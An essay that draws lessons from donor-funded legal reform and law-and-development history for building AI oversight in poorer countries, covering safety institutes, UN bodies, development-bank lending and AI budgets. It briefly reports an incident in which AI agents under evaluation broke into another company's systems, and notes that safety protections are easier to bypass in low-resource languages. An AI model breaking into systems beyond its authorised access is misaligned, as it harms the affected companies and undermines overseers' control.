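# Lessons from donor-funded legal reform for building AI governance capacity

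## What law and development was, and how legal reform aid was meant to work

Law and development is a field of research and foreign aid based on the idea that better laws and legal institutions help poor countries to grow and to govern themselves well. It became an organised movement in the 1960s, when US agencies, foundations and law schools set out to promote development by reforming the law and legal education of poorer countries, chiefly in Latin America and Africa. The movement faded in the 1970s. A second, much larger wave of donor-funded reform, which practitioners call rule-of-law aid, began in the mid-1980s and covered courts, police and legislation.

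The rule of law has no settled definition. Desai and Woolcock, who reviewed the research on these programmes, describe it as a system that lets people know what to expect from others, through durable and enforceable rules that apply equally to everyone under them. Aid agencies have mostly worked from a list of institutions that should provide this, with courts at the top. A common method is the legal transplant, a law or legal institution that one country copies from another. For example, the drafters of Brazil's 1965 capital markets law used US securities law as their guide, and American aid paid for a senior official of the US securities regulator to come to Brazil to help.

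Governments that want to oversee AI now face a similar task. Nearly all frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are in the United States and China. Other governments want some say over how those models affect their citizens, and several have set up or are planning AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and advise government on their risks. Some use other names; Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. Many of these plans rely partly on foreign money and examples, as court reform did.

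### The first wave

In *Law and Development as Anti-Comparative Law*, Kroncke (2012) traces American lawyers' attempts to reshape foreign legal systems to the start of the twentieth century and describes their history since as repeating cycles of failure and optimism. Funding grew in the 1960s because, as Chibundu (1997) explains in *Law in Development*, the Cold War made public and private funders willing to support work that might keep newly independent countries on the capitalist side. The Ford Foundation led the private funders, and in 1966 it created the International Legal Center to sponsor research and help build legal institutions abroad. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) also paid for some projects.

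David Trubek, a lawyer who joined USAID in 1962, became one of the movement's founders and later one of its main critics. *The “Rule of Law” in Development Assistance* (Trubek 2003) describes the reformers' main complaint about the legal systems they found, which they called formalism. They thought that legislators copied foreign codes without asking what the rules would do locally, judges applied the rules mechanically, and practising lawyers issued abstract opinions that did not help anyone get a project built. People then ignored the law because it had little to do with their country's needs. The reformers' remedy was to change the law schools, whose graduates would carry a problem-solving habit into ministries, courts and firms. In hindsight Trubek finds this odd, because the planners had to believe that law schools were independent enough to change easily and also influential enough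 to change everything else. He suspects that they chose law schools partly because many of them had come from elite ones.

Brazil was one of the main testing grounds. Trubek became USAID's legal adviser there in September 1964, a few months after the army had overthrown the government with American encouragement. Trubek (2021), in *From Legal Missionary to Critical Scholar*, recalls his frustration with Brazilian lawyers who would not look for ways around legal obstacles to aid projects. He blamed their training. His director doubted that legal reform mattered but told him to take a million dollars and see what he could do. Trubek found a group of reform-minded Brazilian professors and officials. They ruled out working inside an existing law school because they expected the teachers there to resist, and because the military regime distrusted law schools as old centres of protest. In 1966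 they founded a separate centre, CEPED (its Portuguese initials), which ran a one-year course for practising lawyers, half from the public sector and half from private firms. Students read in advance, argued in class, did role-playing exercises and took a course in economics. USAID paid for the teaching and for visiting American professors, and with the Ford Foundation it sent some graduates to the United States for further degrees.

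By Trubek's account, CEPED was a success, and its graduates went on to important careers in law, government and universities. USAID cut its spending in Brazil in the early 1970s. By then Trubek had left and the project had little support in the local office. Ford offered to continue only if the centre took on the reform of the established law schools, which its founders had chosen to avoid. They refused, and Ford withdrew. Trubek writes that CEPED then closed, but Trubek and Abel (2021), in *The Yale Program in Law and Modernization*, note that a centre of that name still exists. Perhaps the American-funded course ended and the name stayed in use. The teaching was also less American than the donors believed. The Brazilian lecturers had already tried many of the methods in trial seminars and in courses at law offices, notably that of the Canadian-owned Rio Light Company, but they saw no reason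 to correct the donors while the funding continued.

Trubek moved to Yale Law School in 1967. Two years later USAID granted Yale $1,000,000, close to $8 million in 2021 dollars, for a five-year programme in "law and modernization". The seven-page proposal promised to find out which features of traditional legal systems held back modernisation and how to change them. The grant also paid for student fieldwork and brought in scholars from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and many of these students and scholars came to reject the programme's premise. Duncan Kennedy, then a student, confronted Trubek's seminar with the history of colonial Burma, where the British had introduced modern rules on property and contract. The new rules increased rice exports, but the gains went to British capital and Indian moneylenders, and the rules devastated the Burmese peasantry. Trubek and his co-director Richard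 Abel had both left by 1975, to the relief of some senior colleagues, and the programme was over by 1977.

The wider movement ended at about the same time, and its historians disagree on how much its own failures contributed. Trubek stresses that law schools proved harder to change than the reformers had imagined, that transplanted laws went unused, and that economists were losing faith in the state-led growth the new lawyers were supposed to serve. Chibundu quotes a contemporary who held that the movement "was bound to fail, and has failed", but Chibundu does not think its intellectual weaknesses explain its end. He observes that the movement shrank when the foundations stopped funding it. CEPED's history supports him. Its backers thought the project successful, but it closed because two funders changed their priorities, so the end of a programme is weak evidence about whether it worked.

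### The reformers' case against themselves

In 1974 Trubek and Marc Galanter, an expert on Indian law and a former fellow of the Yale programme, published the article *Scholars in Self-Estrangement*. It grew out of a survey of the field that the International Legal Center had commissioned. *A Crisis and its Afterlife* (Buchanan, 2014) calls the article arguably the most cited work on law and development of the previous 40 years. Trubek and Galanter wrote that the movement had relied on an unstated model, which they named liberal legalism. This model took an idealised picture of law in the United States as a description of what law does everywhere. The table compares the model's assumptions, as Trubek quotes them, with what he and others saw happen.

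| Assumption of liberal legalism | What happened |
|---|---|
| Law is "potent": development needs it, and reformers can use it to bring development about. | Often false. Some new laws stayed on the books and nobody followed them. Better-trained lawyers did not change the wider system. |
| Law is "good": legal development improves human welfare. | False in some cases. Local elites captured some of the new laws and put them to other uses. |
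| Universal rules bring more equal treatment and wider participation. | False in some cases. Trubek and Galanter concluded that many reforms could deepen inequality and curb participation. |
| Law restrains arbitrary government, protects freedom and makes rulers responsive. | False in Brazil. In October 1965 the regime abolished the existing parties and sent people accused of security crimes to military courts. |
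| More effective law gives planners more power to raise living standards. | Partly true. Economic law-making improved in places, but the added power could serve an authoritarian government. |

The last two rows troubled the reformers most. They had expected officials and lawyers who learned to respect and use law in commerce to come to respect civil rights as well. Trubek describes the shock of finding that modern commercial law and dictatorship might coexist stably, in which case American help was strengthening the dictatorship. Trubek and Galanter drew their evidence mainly from experience and case studies, which can show that an assumption does not always hold but not how often it fails. They offered no replacement model, only a call for scholars to keep their distance from government programmes and act as critics.

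James Gardner went further in *Legal Imperialism* (1980), a book on American lawyers and foreign aid in Latin America. *The Role of Law*, an essay on a later American programme in central and eastern Europe, quotes his verdict that the help was "inept" and "culturally unaware". With his title, Gardner also made the heavier charge that American lawyers were extending their country's power. Some at Yale had already thought so, including Boaventura de Sousa Santos, a student who had done fieldwork in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro. He saw USAID's whole effort as imperialist and as support for a regime that suppressed free speech.

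Micronesia offers some evidence against these critics. Tamanaha (1995), in *The Lessons of Law-and-Development Studies*, reports that American laws and legal institutions worked reasonably well there. They dealt mostly with serious crimes and commercial transactions and otherwise left alone the traditional systems, which were still effective. On this view, a law of foreign origin can still work, and its scope matters a good deal. But the United States itself administered these small islands for decades, so they are a poor guide to what American advisers could do in a country the size of Brazil. The word imperialism does not fit the Brazilian case very neatly either, because the professors at CEPED took American money to do something they already wanted to do, and turned it down when the terms no longer suited them.

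### The second wave

American funding of court and police reform in Latin America picked up again in the second half of the 1980s, and after the Cold War donors extended the work to eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union, Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Trubek attributes the revival to an alliance between human rights advocates and development banks. The advocates had learned that international treaties protect few people unless domestic courts enforce them. The banks, which had been urging governments to privatise and open their markets, had learned that markets need enforceable contracts and property rights. Both groups wanted independent and efficient courts, but they differed on who should use them and for what.

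Funding was much larger than in the 1960s. The World Bank, which had not directly supported the reform of legal institutions in the first wave, reported in the early 2000s that it had spent $2.9 billion on 330 rule-of-law projects since 1990, an average of just under $9 million each. *The Legal Turn in Late Development Theory* (Krever 2011) cites an International Bar Association directory that lists 1,317 organisations offering help with rule-of-law reform. Programmes in this period also reached well beyond law schools, to judges, prosecutors, court administrators and the drafting of whole codes.

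Many of the new reformers believed that one model of the rule of law suited every country and that governments could impose it from the top. Veterans of the first wave recognised these beliefs from their own earlier work. When Trubek met the managers of USAID's new programme in the early 1990s, he thought they had learned nothing from the first wave.

Thomas Carothers, who directed work on democracy and the rule of law at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, found that many practitioners privately agreed. Carothers (2003), in *Promoting the Rule of Law Abroad*, quotes a colleague with many years of experience in Latin America: "deep down we don't really know what we are doing". He wrote that the first movement had collapsed because the gap between its ambitions and its achievements was too obvious. The second had already lasted longer than the first and was still growing, though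 its practitioners knew hardly more. He attributed this growth to the early 1990s optimism about democracy and markets, which had not yet worn off.

### Five links between a project and its result

Carothers wrote that aid workers did not know whether the rule of law produces growth and democracy, what it consists of, how a country comes to have it, or what any given change in a court or legal code leads to.

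1. Experts diagnose what is wrong by comparing local institutions with a foreign model.
2. The government adopts a new statute.
3. A new or retrained agency takes charge of it.
4. Officials and citizens use the law.
5. Society changes: more investment, less crime, safer rights.

The diagnosis is sound only if the foreign institution produces the good result in its own country, and if the other country's problem is caused by the lack of such an institution. Carothers describes how reformers skipped both questions. They looked for ways a court differed from courts at home and then removed the differences by supplying legal materials where there were none, bringing case management up to Western standards, and rewriting criminal procedure law where detainees lacked protection. They concentrated on courts because most of them were lawyers. Yet only a small share of people in Western countries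 ever deal directly with a court, and one could equally argue that lawmaking, which the programmes mostly neglected, matters more.

A statute is useful only if it suits local conditions, the state can enforce it, and the public understands it. Many projects had shown that rewriting another country's laws on Western models achieves very little otherwise, a pattern researchers call the transplant effect. Carothers was struck that aid projects kept copying Western laws anyway, particularly in commercial law. He suspected that aid agencies had their own interests in using methods that were easy to carry out.

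An agency needs staff who can do the job and have a reason to do it. The American-sponsored reforms in Latin America in the later 1980s at first made little progress because the institutions resisted change. Donors responded by looking for officials with the "will to reform", and then by studying the interests of everyone involved. They found, for instance, that powerful people may benefit from a bad court if it keeps the poor from enforcing their claims to land. Carothers accepts that this was progress, but points out that nobody had learned how to create that will or change those interests. Donors also promoted judicial councils, new bodies that took over the selection and promotion of judges from politicised ministries. The first study of the councils found unimpressive results, and in Argentina and elsewhere they seem to have developed the same faults as the old institutions. An agency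 that copies the form of a foreign one but has none of its ability is an example of isomorphic mimicry.

Whether a reform is used depends on people outside the agency. Research that Carothers cites finds that people obey the law mainly when they think it fair and legitimate, and those qualities come more from politics than from courts. Greater use can also undo a reform's gains. If a slow court speeds up, people who had given up on it may file so many new cases that it slows down again.

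Legal reform aid also assumed that working laws would improve society. Aid agencies assumed that countries need the rule of law to attract foreign investment, yet when Carothers wrote, China was receiving more foreign direct investment than any other developing country and was notorious for lacking Western-style rule of law. He cites a study of post-communist countries which found that weak rule of law was a minor factor in where investors put their money. The study also suggested that legal reform might follow foreign investment, because investors would demand it. In the later 1990s the United States funded faster handling of court cases in Egypt, but it was unclear whether speed is an improvement where courts are politically biased. Donors in China and Vietnam hoped that better commercial justice would spread to political cases. This had not happened in Brazil thirty years before, and Carothers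 knew of no systematic research that supported the hope.

A project that depends on a long sequence of steps can easily fail even when each step looks promising. If each of the five links has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole project has only about a 17% chance of reaching its result (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Strengthening a single link helps only a little. If the chance of getting a good statute rises to 95%, the total rises only to 23%. For the project to have an even chance of success, every link must have about an 87% chance of holding.

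The same figures show how a project can look successful and still fail. The first three links produce a report, a law and an agency, all of which a donor can see and count. All three links hold in 34% of cases. Only 49% of those projects go on to be used and to change anything, so a donor who stops looking once the agency opens will count about twice as many successes as there are.

The value of 0.7 is only an illustration. Real links can hold partly, or reinforce one another, as when a determined minister supports several at once. Nobody could supply the true values in 2003. Carothers blamed this partly on the difficulty of the subject and partly on the people involved. Aid staff changed posts often and were criticized if they spent time on study instead of action, academics had little professional reason to examine aid projects, and the lawyers who ran the projects had rarely learned to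 do empirical research.

Efforts to build AI oversight in countries without a frontier developer follow a comparable sequence. They start with a readiness assessment, a survey of how well a country's laws, skills and infrastructure equip it to deal with AI, which corresponds to the diagnosis in court reform. A national strategy comes next, then an AI safety institute, then tests of AI models. For the tests to matter, a bad result must have a legal consequence, such as a duty on the company to fix the fault or a bar on public bodies buying the model. That consequence must then lead hospitals, banks and ministries to use AI more safely. If each of these six links has a 0.7 chance of holding, the whole sequence holds about 12% of the time. The one difference in order from court reform is that countries set up the agency before they pass the law that would give force to its findings, because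 a strategy is not binding. An institute can therefore test models accurately for years while no company has any duty to act on the results.

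## Who is building AI oversight outside the major AI powers, and who pays

USAID and the Ford Foundation were the two main American funders of legal reform aid in the 1960s. Work on AI in countries without a frontier developer has no comparable lead donor. United Nations offices, the Chinese government, development banks, technology companies, research groups and the countries' own treasuries all take part, and many of their programmes began in 2026. Most of the money they have announced is for using AI, through computing power, training and applications. Much less is for oversight, which means testing AI systems and making and enforcing rules about them.

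### Governments that test models

Several governments that test advanced AI models formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

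The network's work is technical. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and issued their first joint guidance for outside organisations that test models. It explains how to decide what a test is for, choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), keep results comparable, and bring out a model's full capabilities. Singapore, Canada and France also published papers. The French paper is for evaluators short of time, staff and computing power. It advises them to decide first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to run light tests and test further only if those find something. This is probably the most useful advice for a small institute in a poorer country.

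Kenya belonged to the network from the start. The Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that Kenya was the only African member and that Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented it at the first meeting in San Francisco. In February 2026 Thigo said Kenya was still the only member from the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

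Kenya joined before it had much of the legal framework needed to give test results legal effect. The International Science Council (2026), a body that represents scientific organisations, found that Kenya had no dedicated AI law and relied on its Data Protection Act of 2019. Most of its AI research money came from foreign grants and multinational companies. *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* (Njaaga, 2026) puts the cost of the national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 at 152 billion shillings, about $1.2 billion. The strategy covers governance and the spread of AI in health care, farming, schools and public services. In June 2026 the cabinet set up a standing committee to steer the strategy. According to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, the committee is responsible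 for both promoting innovation, productivity and jobs and putting safeguards in place.

India is outside the network and is building its own institute, though official accounts differ on how far it has got. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that the institute was already connecting universities, start-ups, companies and government bodies through a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small centre coordinates partners elsewhere. In July, a news agency report on a minister's answers to parliament, *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), still described the institute as "being established". The two accounts could both be right if the partner universities have started their projects while the centre remains small or unfinished. In October, a Hindustan Times opinion piece, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), warned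 that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world.

Many countries are unlikely to have an institute in the near future, as Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, pointed out at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Her group launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI there with the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. The network's founders want civil society groups to supply some of the evidence that a public institute would otherwise collect.

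Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), a record of the launch, lists the network's five projects for its first year. Members will write benchmarks for several languages, classify the harms AI does to women, study evaluation methods, test whether AI tools help doctors and nurses, and draft guidelines for governments that buy AI systems. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what English-language testing misses. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman whose waters have broken translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could overlook an emergency.

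The purchasing guidelines may turn out to be the most important of the five. Amir Banifatemi of the IT company Cognizant told the meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A ministry can create such a penalty without waiting for a new law by refusing to buy systems that fail a test.

### The United Nations

The UN's programmes are open to every country. Through resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts from all regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist. The Assembly also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do about the evidence the Panel supplies.

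The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the Panel told governments that good rules depend on scientific evidence, but that a government that waits for firm evidence may act too late. In September the Panel published a shorter brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief concludes that stopping this incident was no assurance that people could control more capable agents. It gave governments with no testing staff of their own a free, independent assessment of a failure at an American company.

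A second brief, in November, dealt with AI capacity itself. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the Panel's advice that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own narrow ones, and that spending on data is the most reusable investment and currently the scarcest. More important for oversight, the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, so a country where people speak such a language cannot safely assume that a model that passed its tests in English will behave the same way in the local language. The Panel recommends test sets written with native speakers.

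It is uncertain whether governments will keep trusting the UN's AI Panel. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such bodies lose their authority unless they balance freedom from political influence with an understanding of what governments can use.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva over two days in July 2026, after months of consultations on several continents. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it and published an 18-page summary on 8 September. Child protection was one of the most frequent themes. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij expects that the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will have to work towards common understandings.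 He thinks this will be hard because the presence of every country, which gives the forum its legitimacy, also makes agreement on anything specific less likely.

Training comes under a third UN-backed body, the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which grew out of a call by Saudi Arabia and Kenya. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that fourteen countries had nominated institutions by February 2026. Six are in Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five in Asia (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam). The others are Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide to others, and the members are drafting blueprints for countries without a centre. So far the network is mainly a way to trade help in kind.

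The same few people and places recur across these bodies. Kenya belongs to both the measurement network and the network of centres, and Nairobi hosted the launch of the largest African investment plan. Balaraman Ravindran heads the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, which helped found the Global South network. He sits on the UN Panel, and his institute is India's member of the network of centres. At the Global South launch, he said that several AI safety networks were starting at once, including in Africa and China, and asked them to coordinate. In a country with only a few qualified people, each new network takes up some of their time.

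### China's organisation

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body based in the city and names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among its founding members. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian signatories. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, but no country had formally announced its membership before the signing.

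The founding agreement commits WAICO to promoting cooperation on AI and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are broad, and nothing in the accounts of the signing suggests that WAICO will test models. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. Some UN staff were more guarded. Jason Slater, who leads work on digital technology and AI at the UN Industrial Development Organization, said that UN bodies would be partners of WAICO, but added, "We will observe, we will wait and see."

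China has also pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Net's *New AI initiatives create 'window of opportunity' for developing countries* (2026). That is an average of 1,000 places a year, shared among all of them. India's general training scheme for foreign officials, which dates from 1964, offers about 10,000 funded places a year across all subjects.

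### Development banks and the laws that come with loans

The largest sum on offer in Africa belongs to the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched in Nairobi in February 2026. The $10 billion is a target, which the two sponsors hope to reach by raising $1 billion a year for ten years from governments, development banks, private investors and philanthropies. UNDP (2026) describes three stages in each country: studying where AI could raise productivity, preparing projects for financing, and setting up a platform where investors and governments meet. Work begins in five countries and should reach twenty by the end of 2027.

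The initiative's jobs forecast has varied. eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) reprints the launch announcement, which promised 40 million jobs by 2035. The Italian Embassy in Nairobi (2026) reported up to 45 million from the same forum. In October UNDP wrote of 25 million, without saying why the figure had changed. Because the forecast fell by 15 million in eight months, before the projects had properly begun, it is not much use for judging the initiative later.

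Development banks also shape law through lending. NextBillion's *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs* notes that over the past decade these banks have financed broadband, data centres, digital identity systems and regulatory frameworks in poorer countries. *Multilateral Development Banks and the Legal Fabric of Global Data and AI* examines the rules that accompany this funding. The banks pay for advice on drafting national laws, and they also set norms through loan agreements, project appraisals, operating manuals, risk assessments, terms of reference and playbooks for policymakers. Only some of these documents are binding.

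For example, when a government borrows to build a digital identity system, the bank's appraisal may list a data protection law among the project's requirements. The loan agreement may then use conditionality, making later payments depend on that law. The terms of reference specify what the consultant's draft should contain, and the operating manual sets out how officials should handle the data until the law is in place. If parliament later debates an AI bill, the bill will probably adopt the definitions and exceptions officials are already used to.

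Very few people may be doing this work. Jeremy Ng, a lawyer in the World Bank's legal department, advises governments and project teams in over 20 countries on legal and policy reform for AI and the digital economy, according to his World Bank profile. The measurement network has ten members.

People harmed by these projects have limited means of redress, because development banks have broad legal immunity and the only recourse is the banks' own complaint procedures. *Digitalization, development banks and deficiencies*, a 2026 article, argues that these procedures were developed in response to harms from physical infrastructure and do not suit digital projects. A family that loses its house to a dam knows which project caused the loss, but someone wrongly refused a benefit by a scoring system, years later and in another town, may never find out that a bank paid for the system.

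### Money for use and money for oversight

India's budget allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of spending. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to a question in parliament, breaks down the budget for the government's five-year AI programme as follows (one crore is ten million rupees).

| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | ₹ crore | Share |
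|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre (building Indian models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

India has budgeted about $1.2 billion for its AI programme, including about $2.4 million for safety over five years, or less than half a million dollars a year. The government set aside five times as much for overheads and contingency, and 223 times as much for computing power. The average World Bank rule-of-law project in the 1990s cost nearly four times as much as India's five-year safety allocation. India is spending its own money, so the preferences of foreign donors cannot explain the imbalance.

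The 0.2% is only a rough measure. It dates from December 2024, before the government announced its safety institute, and it leaves out what existing regulators spend on AI. But much of the safety money pays for research that helps developers rather than for oversight. The first eight projects included work on bias in health care systems, making models forget data, and tools for auditing algorithms. In a second round, the government chose five of more than 400 proposals, according to India's Press Information Bureau (2025). If the whole allocation went to these thirteen projects, each would receive about $185,000.

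Oversight should cost less than computing power because it mainly needs people rather than expensive AI chips, so a small share of the budget does not prove neglect. But the response to the second round suggests that India has many more groups willing to do the work than the budget can support.

Actual spending has fallen well short of the plan. *India AI Mission* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, reports ₹19 crore spent in 2024–25, a revised estimate of ₹800 crore for 2025–26, down from the ₹2,000 crore first budgeted, and ₹1,000 crore budgeted for 2026–27. Even if the 2026–27 budget is spent in full, the programme will have used less than a fifth of its total funding after three of its five financial years.

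The same calculation can't be made for Africa from the announcements, but nearly all the items they list support the use of AI. The Italian embassy reports that Cineca (an Italian computing centre), Amazon Web Services and Microsoft will give 130 African innovators 1.5 million hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Each innovator would get about 11,500 hours on average, equal to running one chip nonstop for 16 months. The African Development Bank, UNDP, Google and the training company Apolitical offer free courses that teach officials to understand and use AI in their work, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026).

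The AI 10 Billion Initiative leaves some room for oversight. Developing Telecoms' *African AI initiative seeks to mobilise up to US$10 billion by 2035* (2026) lists trust as one of the initiative's five priorities, alongside data, computing power, skills and capital, and includes policy frameworks among the things the initiative will fund. But the results UNDP described in October were all applications: advice for farmers in their own languages, credit for market traders, quality control in factories and support for clinical decisions.

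### What the programmes count

A form target counts what a programme sets up, such as an agency or a course, while a function target measures what the programme achieves. The table's last column gives the figures or products each programme's backers have reported so far.

| Programme | Backers | Money or help in kind | For whom | What it delivers | What its backers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
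| Measurement network | Ten members; Britain coordinates | Members' expertise | Outside evaluators | Testing guidance | Documents |
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | 40 experts; consultations | All UN members | Scientific reports; a forum | Documents and meetings |
| UN network of centres | 14 countries with UN support | Services on offer sheets | Countries that want training | Courses, blueprints | Members, trainees, completions |
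| WAICO | China and 28 other signatories | Separate Chinese pledge of 5,000 training places | Mainly developing countries | A founding agreement | Signatories |
| IndiaAI safety work | Indian government | ₹20.46 crore over five years | Indian universities and research groups | Research projects; an institute | Projects chosen |
| Global South network | Five research and civil society groups | Microsoft offered infrastructure investment and data | Communities, public buyers | Benchmarks, purchasing guidelines | Planned projects |
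| AI 10 Billion | African Development Bank, UNDP | Target of $1 billion a year | Five African countries, then twenty | Country studies, projects ready for finance | Forecasts of jobs and growth |

AI 10 Billion comes closest to a function target, because people would notice jobs and growth. But these are results of using AI rather than overseeing it, and it will be hard to tell which jobs the initiative created and which would have come anyway. The other entries record activity, partly because a network that started in February cannot show much by December.

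Activity figures can also make a programme look more successful than it is. Women Elevate, a Saudi online AI course that its organisers presented as a success for the UN network of centres, reports that 29,000 women registered in a year, 6,000 from 86 countries completed the training, and 89% of students finish. But 6,000 is only 21% of 29,000, so the 89% must refer to a smaller group, presumably the women who started the lessons. The course may well be good, and over 300 women in Kenya's foreign ministry have taken a version of it, but none of these figures measures whether anyone does her job differently afterwards.

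A function target for oversight would count, for example, the faults that testers found and companies then fixed, or the unsafe systems that ministries declined to buy. In the same July report where it described its institute as unfinished, India's government instead counted 58 centres of excellence, 543 data laboratories, 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries and 686 fellowships.

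## Imported templates: when copied laws work and when they do not

Most governments that want a law on AI will copy at least part of it from other governments' laws. Copying saves time, and a ministry with few lawyers may have no other way to finish a bill. But the court reformers found that copied statutes often went unused. Around 2000, two economists and a lawyer proposed an explanation and tested it on data from 49 countries.

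### How a law comes into use

*Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) argues that a law works only if people find it meaningful. Few citizens know the text of a statute, but they know the ideas behind it and can ask a lawyer about the rest. If a rule makes sense to them and solves a problem they have, they sign contracts under it and go to court over it. They also want courts and regulators that enforce it, and are readier to pay for them. Their cases give judges and lawyers material to work with. As judges settle what unclear words mean and apply the rule to new situations, the law becomes more useful and more people turn to it.

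A government that copies a foreign statute gets the words without the history behind them. Even a ban on stealing is hard to apply where villagers own land in common, because it may be unclear whether a herder who overgrazes the shared pasture has stolen anything. Judges in the country that wrote the law could rely on local habits to decide, but those habits may be quite different in the country that copies it. Officials who can't see the point of a rule tend to ignore it or apply it in ways its drafters never intended. People then trust the courts less and bring fewer cases, so judges get fewer chances to improve the law.

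China's early twentieth-century company law shows how a copied rule can spread in name only. Many firms started calling themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses. Relatives already supplied these firms with money and made sure they paid their debts, so the owners did not need the new legal form.

### The test on 49 countries

Berkowitz and colleagues took their sample from earlier work by La Porta and three co-authors, who had argued that the source of a country's law matters most, and that English common law protects investors better than the French, German or Scandinavian legal families. Berkowitz's team focused instead on how each country had acquired its law, mostly in the nineteenth century. They classified ten countries as origins, which had developed their legal systems largely by themselves, and 39 as transplants. They called a transplant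 "receptive" if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or at least made an informed choice between models, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, as British settlers in Australia did.

| Group | Countries | Examples | OECD members at the start of 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origins | 10 | Britain, France, Germany, United States | 10 |
| Receptive transplants | 11 | Australia, Japan, Argentina, Chile | 8 |
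| Unreceptive transplants | 28 | Colombia, India, Kenya, Singapore | 4 |

The last column counts members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries.

To measure how well each legal system worked, the team combined five ratings from 1980 to 1995: the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and low risks that the government would seize property or break contracts. The resulting legality index runs from 8.5 to 21.9 in the sample. They then estimated how much of a country's score its history could predict:

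legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (if an unreceptive transplant) − 2.1 (if in the French family) + 4.3 (if an OECD member)

Countries' scores on the index have a standard deviation of 4.32, so an unreceptive transplant scores about 70% of a standard deviation lower than an otherwise similar country. The equation omits receptive transplants because the team could not distinguish their scores from those of the origin countries. With only eleven receptive transplants, this does not show that the two groups are equal.

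The paper's worked example is Colombia, which copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its legislators dropped a rule that companies needed state approval while the rule was still common in Europe. They later brought it back from a Chilean model, after most other countries had relaxed it. The records contain no reason for either change. In the paper's second equation, each extra point of legality is associated with about 39% more income. Removing the three-point penalty for careless copying would therefore multiply Colombia's 1994 income of $1,400 a head by about 2.7, to $3,785, close to the level of Mexico or Uruguay. Copying the German code just as carelessly would have raised income only to $2,690, and copying the English code would have made no difference.

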